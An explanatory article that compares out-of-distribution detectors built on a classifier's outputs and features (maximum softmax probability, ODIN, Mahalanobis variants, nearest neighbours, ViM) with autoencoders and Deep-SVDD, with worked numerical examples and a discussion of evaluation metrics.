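# Do out-of-distribution detectors built on a classifier's deep features beat autoencoders and Deep-SVDD?

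## What are the two kinds of detector, and how are their errors counted?

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to assign every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the picture belongs to none of them. A classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will label a photograph of an apple as a bird, a truck or something else from its list. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a second check that flags such inputs so that a person or a fallback procedure can deal with them.

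Classifier-based detectors take numbers that the classifier computes on the way to its answer and test whether those numbers are typical. Classifier-independent detectors train a separate model of normal data instead of using the classifier. On natural photographs, classifier-based detectors usually do better, as *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (Song, Sehwag and colleagues, 2020) found in a comparison of six detectors. There are exceptions, which depend on the data and on how the classifier was trained.

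### A label for every input

A classifier often assigns a high probability to its wrong answers on inputs unlike its training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, showed that popular networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also give a high probability to an arbitrary known class when shown a picture of an unknown one. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022) tested a standard chest X-ray classifier on X-rays of other body parts and on ordinary photographs, and the classifier's output separated them from chest X-rays no better than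 chance.

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck). A classifier trained on it turns a picture's pixels into a new list of numbers at each layer. The list at an inner layer, often the last one before the output, is the picture's deep features. In ResNet-18, a common small network, that last list has 512 entries. A final step combines the features into ten logits, one raw score per class. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives ten probabilities that add up to 1.

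Suppose the apple gets a logit of 4 for "bird" and 0 for each of the other nine classes. Softmax then gives "bird" a probability of about 86%. If the "bird" logit were 6, the probability would be 98%. Logits of −6 for "bird" and −10 for every other class may describe an apple better, but they also give 86%. Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits, so it can give a class a high probability even when the input matches that class badly, as long as it matches the others much worse.

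Shafaei and colleagues give several reasons against adding an eleventh class for "none of these". It is unclear whether "none" should cover all other natural photographs or every possible grid of pixels, no finite training sample represents either, and the model would have to be much larger to learn the difference. The classifier's existing output can still help, because Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that the top probability, though misleading as a measure of confidence, tends to be lower for foreign inputs than for familiar ones. Classifier-based detectors try to extract more information from signals of this kind.

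### Near and far

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from another source, usually with classes the classifier never learned. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, a truck photograph from the same collection that was not used in training is ID, and the apple is OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detectors, formally defines a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has practically none. For example, a car is OOD for a set of labelled animals because a car with the label "car" never occurs there.

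Zhang and colleagues count a blurry image of a dog as ID because it still shows a dog, which the classifier should recognise. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) counts a blurry chest X-ray as OOD, along with a side view sent to a model trained on frontal views, because a diagnostic tool should reject badly prepared images. Both definitions suit their purposes, but a detector that flags blur is rewarded under the second and penalised under the first, so scores from the two benchmarks do not measure quite the same skill.

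OOD data also vary in how much they differ from the training data. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) gives two examples for a model trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of animals, plants, vehicles and household objects. Photographs of house numbers are far-OOD for this model because they differ from the training images in class and clearly differ in appearance. CIFAR-10 images are near-OOD because they are small photographs in much the same style and differ mainly in which objects they show. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, separates near-OOD from far-OOD in the same way.

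Near-OOD and far-OOD data are harder to separate for ImageNet, because few pictures are obviously far from all of its thousand varied classes. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the ImageNet test sets into near and far by how well detectors did on them. So when a paper reports that detectors do worse on near-OOD data for ImageNet, this is partly a result of how the test sets were sorted.

### Which detectors consult the classifier

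Song and colleagues sorted their six detectors by whether each depends on the classifier and whether it needs OOD examples. The table adds a column for class labels.

| Detector | Consults the classifier? | Depends on class labels? | Use of OOD examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Yes | Yes, through the classifier's training | Calibration |
| Mahalanobis | Yes | Yes, through that training and for its class averages | Calibration |
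| Network Agnostophobia | Yes | Yes, through the classifier's training | Training |
| Outlier Exposure | Yes | Yes, through the classifier's training | Training |
| Autoencoder | No | No | None |
| Deep-SVDD | No | No | None |

ODIN thresholds the classifier's top probability after some adjustments, and the Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average. Network Agnostophobia and Outlier Exposure both train the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a supplied set of OOD pictures. An autoencoder detector compresses the input, rebuilds it, and flags it if the copy is poor. Deep-SVDD (Deep Support Vector Data Description) trains a network to map normal data close to one point and flags inputs that land far from it.

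Most surveys divide the field differently. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) has four groups: methods based on classification, density, distance and reconstruction. That scheme doesn't suit this comparison because it groups the Mahalanobis detector with Deep-SVDD as distance methods, although only the Mahalanobis detector uses the classifier. Cao and colleagues come closer by separating methods that use the task classifier from methods that need an auxiliary model, such as an autoencoder. They also note that an auxiliary model has the practical advantage of still working when the main system does something other than classification. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe the corresponding trade-off for detectors built into a model. These are efficient because one algorithm does both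 the main task and the detection, but their performance depends on the model's.

### Three differences that travel with this one

Every detector in the table that uses the classifier also uses class labels and OOD examples, while the two independent detectors use neither. If the classifier-based group performs better, the advantage may come from the classifier's features, the labels, or the OOD examples.

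Class labels are the easiest of these to overlook. A CIFAR-10 classifier learns from 50,000 labeled images. An autoencoder can train on the same images, but it treats them as a single group, as Yang and colleagues note of anomaly detectors in general. The labels indicate which differences between images matter (frog or truck) and which do not (green or brown background).

Pretraining on outside data is a separate advantage, and can be a large one. Fort and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection of millions of photographs, and trained it further on CIFAR-100. On the near-OOD task with CIFAR-10 images, they reached 96%, up from a previous best of 85%, on a scale where 50% is guessing. ImageNet-21k includes cars, ships and frogs, so the supposedly unknown classes were hardly new to the network. Comparing such a detector with an autoencoder trained from scratch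 on CIFAR-100 therefore compares two amounts of data as well as two methods.

A detector may use OOD examples in training, or only as calibration outliers, which set its threshold, weights or other settings. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced ODIN in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. They held out 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, picked the settings that worked best on them, and tested on the rest of the same dataset. *Generalized ODIN* (2020), a later variant, dropped this step for one of the settings because the original procedure chose a new value for every OOD dataset in the benchmark. A deployed system cannot do that, because nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs it will receive.

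Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant for ODIN. Shafaei and colleagues, who tested a much wider range of methods, found that tuning and testing on the same kind of outlier gives results that are too optimistic, and proposed tuning on one outlier dataset and testing on another. Zhang and colleagues adopted a similar rule, with no classes shared between the tuning and test outliers. A few examples are enough to bias a comparison. Fort and colleagues' 96% rose to 98.7% with a single training image from each OOD class.

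### Counting the errors

Every detector scores how normal an input is, and the operator sets a threshold. Inputs that score above the threshold go to the classifier, and the detector rejects the rest.

Liang and colleagues define a "positive" as an ID input, and Song and colleagues follow this convention. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts, and a false positive is an OOD input that it accepts. In medical tests and burglar alarms, by contrast, a positive usually signals the abnormal case.

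Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images, with the threshold set so that 950 of the ID images pass. The TPR is then 95%. If 300 of the OOD images also pass, the false positive rate (FPR) at 95% TPR is 30%. A lower FPR is better, and a detector whose scores carry no information accepts about 95% of both sets, so chance level is an FPR of about 95%, not 50%. The 95% TPR setting is only a convention; according to *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023), some papers use 80%.

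The other common measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR as the threshold moves through all its values. This equals the probability that a random ID input gets a more normal score than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Fort and colleagues' percentages are AUROCs. They also tried to tell CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images by eye, and estimated human performance at 96%.

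Two detectors can have the same AUROC but very different FPRs at 95% TPR. If a detector scores 90% of OOD images below every ID image and the other 10% above every ID image, its AUROC is 90% and its FPR is 10%. If another detector scores every OOD image just above the lowest tenth of the ID images, its AUROC is also 90%, but its FPR is 100%, because a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts every OOD image. Real cases are milder. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, the same detector scored best on both measures for eight of nine kinds of anomaly.

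Papers also differ on which class is positive. Zhang and colleagues used ID in the first version of their benchmark and later switched to OOD. The switch does not change AUROC, but it does change FPR at 95% TPR. With OOD as the positive class, that metric is literally the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, which is how *What Information Matters?* (2026) describes it. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical benchmark, names OOD as the positive class but measures FPR at the point where the detector accepts 95% of ID data. The definition is therefore worth checking before comparing two such figures.

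Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. If the detector from the example, with its 30% FPR, receives 10,000 inputs of which 1% are OOD, it stops 70 of the 100 OOD inputs and passes 30. It also refuses 5% of the 9,900 normal inputs, which is 495, so about seven in eight of the 565 refused inputs are normal. The AUROC is the same as with equal numbers of normal and OOD inputs, which is why *What Information Matters?* warns that it can look too good when OOD inputs are rare.

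Whether 30 missed inputs or 495 needless refusals is the bigger problem depends on the job. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) treats missed inputs as the more serious error in safety-critical work. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) stresses the burden of reviewing every flagged input, and describes a low share of OOD inputs as standard in production. A lower FPR at 95% TPR does not reduce the number of needless refusals to review. If it falls from 30% to 10%, 10 OOD inputs pass instead of 30, but the detector still refuses 495 normal ones, because the 95% setting fixes that number in advance.

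Even the figure of 495 holds only if normal data stay as they were when the operator set the threshold. In the experiments in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, detectors calibrated on training data flagged 1.94 times as many normal inputs as intended, because the normal data had drifted between training and test. At that ratio, the 495 would become about 960.

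## How do detectors that read a trained classifier work?

### The top probability

The simplest classifier-based detector uses the classifier's top probability as its score. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline, and later papers usually call it maximum softmax probability. The detector needs no OOD examples, no retraining and almost no computation beyond the prediction.

The baseline ranks inputs better than the classifier's overconfidence would suggest. In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave photographs of scenes an average top probability of 72%, but the AUROC was still 95% because CIFAR-10 images usually scored higher. A digit classifier gave typeset characters an average top probability of 92%, and the AUROC fell to 85%. The AUROC was lower on text. It was 75% for a classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics and tested on posts from five others,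 and 61% for a grammar tagger trained on newspaper articles and tested on weblogs.

### ODIN

ODIN, a method from Liang and colleagues, also thresholds the top probability, but it makes one change to the softmax formula and another to the image.

The change to the formula is to divide every logit by a constant *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax:

p(x; T) = exp(f_top / T) / [exp(f_1 / T) + … + exp(f_N / T)]

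Here f_1 to f_N are the logits for the N classes and f_top is the largest of them. Ordinary softmax has T = 1. Suppose a three-class classifier gives a photograph of a dog logits of 6 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 0 for "truck". The table compares the photograph's top probability at three temperatures with that of an OOD image whose logits are 3.64, 0 and 0.

| Temperature | Dog (6, 3, 0) | OOD image (3.64, 0, 0) |
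|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| 1,000 | 33.43% | 33.41% |

At a temperature of 1, the two images score as equally normal. The exponentials make the score depend mostly on the gap between the top logit and its closest rival, so the dog image scores lower because dogs resemble cats, and the large gap between "dog" and "truck" hardly helps. At a temperature of 1,000, both scores are close to one third, and how far each is from one third depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others. That gap is 4.5 for the dog and 3.64 for the OOD image, so the dog now ranks as more normal. The difference between the scores is tiny, but a threshold can still separate them.

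Liang and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. On average, the top logit stood further above the rest on ID images than on OOD images, and the remaining logits were more spread out. They suggest this is because some classes share features while others have little in common. Raising the temperature above about 100 brought little further benefit. Temperatures this high make the probabilities useless as measures of confidence. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that methods for correcting a classifier's confidence use much lower temperatures.

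The change to the image is a small nudge to every pixel. ODIN computes the gradient of the log of the top probability, which gives the direction and rate at which that quantity changes with each pixel value. It then moves each pixel by a fixed small amount ε in whichever direction raises the top probability:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log p(x; T))

Liang and colleagues' detector changes each pixel by a small amount, ε, to raise the classifier's top probability. This reverses an attack that changes pixels to lower the probability of the correct class. For small ε, the log of the top probability rises by about ε times the sum of its absolute gradients with respect to the pixels. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for in-distribution (ID) images than for out-of-distribution (OOD) images with the same top probability, so the change tends to raise ID scores more than OOD scores.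 If ε is too large, the approximation becomes inaccurate and detection gets worse.

ODIN then runs the altered image through the classifier, computes the top probability at temperature T, and accepts the image if that probability exceeds the threshold. On a DenseNet (a common type of image network) trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut the FPR at 95% TPR from 34.7% to 4.3% for cropped images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The gain nearly disappeared on near-OOD data. When Liang and colleagues trained the network on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD data, the FPR fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

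Sources disagree about which of the two changes matters more. The 2021 survey credits temperature with the larger effect in general. *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Berger, Paschali and colleagues, 2021) tested each change alone and found the opposite. On CIFAR-10 against photographs of house numbers, the baseline AUROC was 93.9%. Temperature alone raised it to 95.1%, the nudge alone to 96.8%, and both together to 96.4%. On a chest X-ray task, temperature alone left the AUROC at the baseline's 67.8%, and the nudge raised it to 84.1%.

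Changing the temperature could not change the order of the images in the X-ray task because that classifier had only two classes. Its top probability depended only on the gap between the two logits, and a larger gap gives a higher probability at every temperature. Berger and colleagues also computed the gradient at a temperature of 1, whereas Liang and colleagues used the raised temperature, so their methods differed slightly. In the X-ray task, nearly every prediction was close to 100% after the nudge, and a temperature of 5 made it easier to choose a threshold by spreading the scores out.

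ODIN scores inputs using the classifier's outputs rather than its deep features. Computing the gradient involves the whole network, but ODIN never compares an input's features with those of the training images. A good result for ODIN is therefore evidence that a classifier's outputs are useful, but only indirect evidence about its deep features.

### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the features themselves. They treated the training features of each class as a Gaussian cloud, which is a bell curve in many dimensions, and measured how far a new input's features lie from the nearest cloud. In its basic form the method has four steps:

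1. Run every training image through the classifier and record its feature vector z.
2. Average the vectors of each class k to get the class mean μ_k.
3. Subtract from each vector the mean of its own class, pool the differences from all classes, and compute their covariance matrix C. This matrix records how much each feature varies and how features vary together.
4. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean, d_k = (z − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ_k). The score is minus the smallest of these distances.

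The covariance matrix is easier to estimate when all classes share it. With 512 features, the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class to estimate them from, but pooling the classes gives 50,000.

Multiplying by C⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much the training features vary along it. Suppose a classifier has two features and two classes, with means at (0,0) and (10,0). Within each class, the horizontal feature has a variance of 4, the vertical feature has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. The squared distance is then the squared horizontal difference divided by 4, plus the squared vertical difference divided by 0.25.

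The points (2,0) and (0,2) are both 2 units from the first mean in ordinary distance. The squared Mahalanobis distance of (2,0) is 4/4 = 1, and that of (0,2) is 4/0.25 = 16. This puts (2,0) one standard deviation from the mean, which is common, and (0,2) four standard deviations away, which is very rare. Both points are further from the second mean, with squared distances of 16 and 41, so their smallest squared distances are 1 and 16. If the features are Gaussian, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is about 6, so the detector would accept (2,0) and reject (0,2).

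A softmax classifier built from the same two clouds would rank the two points in the opposite order. If the classes are equally common, the probability of the first class is 99.94% at (2,0) and 99.9996% at (0,2). The vertical feature doesn't affect these probabilities because both classes have the same vertical mean. The point (0,200) would therefore also get 99.9996%, although its squared Mahalanobis distance is 160,000.

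The algebra behind this example is also how Lee and colleagues justified their method. Multiplied out, the squared distance is

d_k = zᵀC⁻¹z − 2μ_kᵀC⁻¹z + μ_kᵀC⁻¹μ_k

For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, the probability of class k is proportional to exp(−d_k / 2) times the frequency of the class. The term zᵀC⁻¹z in d_k is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. This leaves a constant plus a weighted sum of the features in the exponent, as in a softmax classifier. Lee and colleagues reasoned that the features of a trained softmax classifier might therefore be Gaussian.

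This argument is weak because classes that are not Gaussian can also lead to softmax probabilities. In an experiment, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, and this was as accurate as the original classifier on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house-number dataset. That result supports the placement of the class means, but it is weaker evidence that each class's features have the assumed Gaussian shape. The term that cancels in softmax matters more for detection. The Mahalanobis distance keeps this term, which grows as features move away from the origin in unusual directions.

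### Input change and several layers

Lee and colleagues added two refinements. One changes the input slightly, as ODIN does, but moves each pixel in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class mean.

The other refinement is to use several layers. Early layers respond to more basic properties of an image, and on some OOD datasets they separated OOD from in-distribution images better than the last layer did. At each chosen layer ℓ, Lee and colleagues averaged each feature map (a grid of activations for one feature) to a single number, then computed that layer's own class means and covariance to obtain a score M_ℓ. The final score is a weighted sum, α_1M_1 + … + α_LM_L.

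The weights come from logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a two-way classifier. Lee and colleagues fitted it on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 calibration outliers from the same OOD dataset that they tested on. A layer that does not help detect those outliers gets a weight near zero. They used the same images to choose the size of the nudge.

The table shows what each refinement added for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD data. Lee and colleagues reported the share of OOD images rejected, which is 100% minus the FPR.

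| Detector | FPR at 95% TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 67.53% | 89.88% |
| ODIN | 13.45% | 96.65% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 45.49% | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis with input change | 7.74% | 98.30% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 8.55% | 98.37% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 3.58% | 99.14% |

The plain Mahalanobis detector did much worse than ODIN here, but ODIN's settings were tuned on OOD images, while the plain Mahalanobis detector has nothing to tune. Its FPR was about a third lower than that of the top probability, which is a fairer comparison because neither method uses OOD images. The fair comparison for ODIN is the Mahalanobis detector with only the input change added, which had an FPR of 7.74% against ODIN's 13.45%. Features beat outputs in both comparisons, but most of the drop in FPR from 67.53% to 3.58% came with the tuned refinements.

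The full detector also beat ODIN on all 18 combinations of network, training set and OOD set that Lee and colleagues tried, but the margin varied greatly. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on indoor and outdoor scenes from the LSUN dataset, ODIN's FPR was 58.8% and the Mahalanobis detector's was 8.6%. When the DenseNet was trained on CIFAR-10 instead, the figures were 3.8% and 2.8%.

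Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison, replacing the calibration outliers with adversarial images, which are ID images changed slightly to fool the classifier. Some results barely changed, but others got much worse. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the Mahalanobis detector's FPR rose from 3.6% to 24.2%, and ODIN's rose from 13.4% to 59.7%. When the training set was CIFAR-100 instead, the Mahalanobis detector's FPR rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. ODIN's reached 87.8%, worse than the 79.7% for the untuned top probability.

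The Mahalanobis detector still beat ODIN in all 18 cases when both were tuned on adversarial images. Lee and colleagues also say that their detector tuned on adversarial images beats ODIN tuned on real OOD images. By FPR, this holds in 15 of the 18 cases in their results, and the three exceptions all have house numbers as OOD data.

The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC stayed high when the ResNet was trained on fewer images or on images with partly random labels, while the AUROCs of ODIN and the top-probability detector fell.

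Using several layers did not work as well on ImageNet. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested it on BiT, a large network, and got an average AUROC of 56% over four OOD datasets, compared with 86.6% using the last layer alone. Most later work uses only the last layer before the logits, but *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) combines features from early and late layers in one space. It warns that layer weights fitted on OOD data may be tied to the particular outliers used.

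"Mahalanobis" in a benchmark table can mean two different detectors. The full version uses several layers, changes the input and calibrates on outliers. The other uses a single layer and no OOD data, and it can do much worse on far-OOD images.

### Directions that all classes share

Lee and colleagues' image tests did not include a near-OOD task like CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports results for that task on a network trained from scratch. The plain Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 74.9%, lower than the 80.1% from using the classifier's top probability as the score.

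They traced the problem to the distance adding up contributions from every direction in feature space. In the 120 directions where the training features varied most, CIFAR-10 images were clearly further from the class means than CIFAR-100 images. The two sets looked alike in the remaining directions, but there were so many of these that their sum obscured the difference in the first 120.

Relative Mahalanobis distance removes this shared part. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the labels, and subtracts the distance to that Gaussian from the distance to each class:

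relative d_k = d_k − d_0

The score is again minus the smallest value over the classes. A direction that does not distinguish the classes contributes about equally to d_k and d_0, so its contribution cancels when d_0 is subtracted from d_k. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose to 81.0%, slightly above the AUROC obtained with the top probability.

The subtraction can also remove useful information, as the two-feature example shows. With equally large classes, the overall mean is (5,0), and the overall variances are 29 horizontally and 0.25 vertically. The point (2,0) then has a relative distance of 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. The point (0,2), which the plain distance flagged, has 16 − 16.86 = −0.86, so it now counts as the more normal of the two. Its score fell this far because it deviates only vertically, and the classes do not differ in that direction. The change improves detection if such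 deviations are noise, but harms it if they are what makes OOD inputs different.

The correction also matters less for some networks. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained image model on CIFAR-100, the plain distance reached 94.4% and the relative distance 93.1%. They conjecture that fine-tuning removes features that do not help separate the classes. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix instead. On near-OOD tests with a ResNet-18, this raised the plain Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC from 68.8% to 79.8%.

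### Clouds that are not Gaussian

How well the Mahalanobis distance works depends on how closely the features of each class fit a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as every other class. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied a statistical test to the features of each class and found that they were not Gaussian. Their detector makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution.

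The k-nearest-neighbor detector stores the feature vector of each training image, divided by its length so that only its direction remains. For example, the vector (3,4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). The detector scales a new input's features the same way and computes their Euclidean distance to every stored vector. The score is minus the distance to the k-th nearest one. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet. The detector needs neither class means nor a covariance matrix, and the threshold depends only on in-distribution data. Labels still affect the score indirectly, because the classifier learned its features from them.

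Dividing each feature vector by its length lowered the FPR on ImageNet by about 61 percentage points. ID images tended to have longer feature vectors than OOD images, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Without the division, ID images could therefore look isolated.

With the same CIFAR-10 classifier, the nearest-neighbour detector, which drops the Gaussian assumption, had an average FPR of 29.2% across five OOD sets, against 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance. Its FPR also varied less between sets. The Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five sets, including house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%), but its average was higher because it accepted 68% and 84% of the images in two sets of scene photographs.

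Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, still fitted Gaussian clouds to the feature vectors, but first divided each vector by its length. They wanted to explain why the Mahalanobis distance works very well on some ImageNet classifiers and poorly on others that are just as accurate. In the bad cases, the lengths of the feature vectors varied far more, both within and between classes, than they would in Gaussian clouds with a shared covariance. Inputs with short feature vectors got small distances whether they were ID or OOD, so the detector accepted many OOD images. Plain black or single-colour images often passed for this reason.

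Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the class means and covariance, and does the same to each new input:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖

Mahalanobis++ leaves the rest of the method unchanged. It lowered the average false positive rate (FPR) from 42.5% to 34.9% across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD datasets. One classifier failed 14 of 17 tests on simple artificial images when using the plain Mahalanobis distance, but none when using Mahalanobis++.

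The FPR rose for three of the 44 classifiers. Two of them came from a training recipe whose feature lengths were already close to those expected under the Gaussian assumption, so there was little to correct. This fits Müller and Hein's explanation and means that the same detector can need the correction on one network but not on another. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on this work by measuring how much an input's distances to the class means vary.

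### Combining features and logits

Detectors that measure distances in feature space don't use the weights that turn the classifier's features into logits. Detectors that use only the logits miss differences in the features that don't change the logits. If a classifier turns 512 features into ten logits, at least 502 independent directions in feature space have no effect on any logit, so an input can differ from all the training data along those directions and still produce ordinary logits.

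ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines the two sources of information. It first finds the principal subspace, which is spanned by the directions in which the training features vary most. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 directions for networks with more than 1,500 features and 512 for smaller ones. The residual of a new feature vector is the part that lies outside this subspace. In the two-feature example, if the principal subspace is the horizontal axis, the residual of (2,0) has length 0 and that of (0,2) has length 2.

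ViM multiplies the length of the residual by a constant α and adds the result to the classifier's logits as an extra "virtual" class. The constant makes the virtual logit as large, on average over the training images, as the top real logit. Softmax over the enlarged list then gives the virtual class a probability, which is the OOD score:

ViM(x) = exp(α‖r‖) / [exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_N) + exp(α‖r‖)]

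where r is the residual. For the dog photograph with logits 6, 3 and 0, a virtual logit of 6 gives an OOD score of 49%, and a virtual logit of 9 gives 95%. An input looks foreign if its residual is large or if all its real logits are small, which ordinary softmax cannot register. ViM needs no OOD examples and no retraining.

On the BiT network, ViM's average AUROC over four OOD datasets was 90.9%, compared with 86.6% for the Mahalanobis distance. ViM helped least on iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals, where it came third among nine detectors. Those images had the smallest residuals of the four datasets, with an average length of 4.65, compared with 8.16 for close-ups of textures.

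## How do autoencoder and Deep-SVDD detectors work, and why do they miss outliers?

Autoencoders and Deep-SVDD both train a network to do one task on normal images. An autoencoder learns to copy the images, while Deep-SVDD learns to map them close to one point. Both methods assume that the network will do its task badly on outliers, but training doesn't enforce this because the training data includes no outliers.

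### Compress and rebuild

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an input of n numbers into a shorter list, the code, and the decoder turns the code back into n numbers. The layer that holds the code is the bottleneck. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and its code might have 128. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the reconstruction error, which is usually the mean squared difference between the input x and its copy x̂:

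error(x) = [(x_1 − x̂_1)² + … + (x_n − x̂_n)²] / n

The detector uses this error as its score. The idea is that normal images have a lot in common, so a short code can describe them. For example, handwritten zeros differ mainly in width, slant and stroke thickness. A code that records only these properties cannot describe a 4, so the copy of a 4 should be poor.

An autoencoder's output depends heavily on the size of its bottleneck. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) describes the two extremes. Without compression, the network can learn to copy every input, and if the code shrinks to one fixed value, the best it can do is return the average training image.

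The best code size between these extremes varies even among similar tasks. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (Denouden, Salay and colleagues, 2018) trained a separate autoencoder on each digit in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and treated the other nine digits as OOD. With a code of 16 numbers, the FPR at 95% TPR was 9% for the autoencoder trained on zeros and 100% for the one trained on twos. With 128 numbers, the FPR for zeros rose to 76%. Normal data alone give little help in choosing the code size, because an autoencoder with a longer code tends to reproduce normal images better whether or not it also reproduces OOD images.

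### Perfect copies of distant points

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, proved that simple autoencoders can copy an input perfectly however far it lies from the training data. They began with principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses data by keeping only the d directions in which the training data vary most. These directions are the columns of a matrix V. Each has length 1 and they are at right angles to one another, so VᵀV is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. For an input written as a row x, with the mean of the data already subtracted, the code is xV and the copy is

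x̂ = xVVᵀ

Now choose any d numbers, call the list c, and construct the input a = cVᵀ. Its copy is

â = aVVᵀ = c(VᵀV)Vᵀ = cVᵀ = a

The copy equals the input, so the error is zero for every choice of c. The training codes occupy a limited region. As c moves outwards from the edge of that region, a gets arbitrarily far from every training point while the error stays at zero.

A linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder are both matrices, has the same weakness. When its training error is as low as possible, the encoder is VC for some invertible matrix C, and the decoder is C⁻¹Vᵀ. Multiplying them cancels C, so the copy of x is again xVVᵀ.

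Suppose all the training points lie on the diagonal between (1,1) and (10,10), and the code is a single number. The best linear autoencoder then replaces both coordinates with their average. It reconstructs (100,100) with zero error, and it reconstructs (1,−1) as (0,0), with a mean squared error of (1² + 1²)/2 = 1. The detector therefore rates (100,100) as more normal than (1,−1), although (100,100) is 127 units from the nearest training point and (1,−1) is only 2 units away. This happens because the error measures how far a point lies from the diagonal line, and most of that line contains no data.

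Pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how far apart two images can be. But an autoencoder may still copy images well in large regions that contain no training images.

### Nonlinear networks

Practical autoencoders are nonlinear. Many use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the diagonal example, a ReLU encoder could output the average of the two coordinates, or zero if the average is negative. The point (−100,−100) then has a code of 0, and the autoencoder reconstructs it as (0,0), with an error of 10,000, so the detector catches it. The autoencoder still reconstructs (100,100) perfectly, because the average is positive and the unit behaves like a linear one.

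Bouman and Heskes found the same pattern in networks they trained on two-dimensional data. Their datasets were a single Gaussian cloud, two separate clouds and a banana-shaped curve, and most of the networks had layers of 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 units. With ReLU units, the networks copied points almost perfectly in areas well outside the training data, in some places better than in much of the normal region. This is probably because no more units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data, so the network acts as a linear network there.

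Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, did not extrapolate in this way. But when the data formed two clouds, the sigmoid network had a band of low error in the gap between them. Sigmoid units are also harder to train in deep networks.

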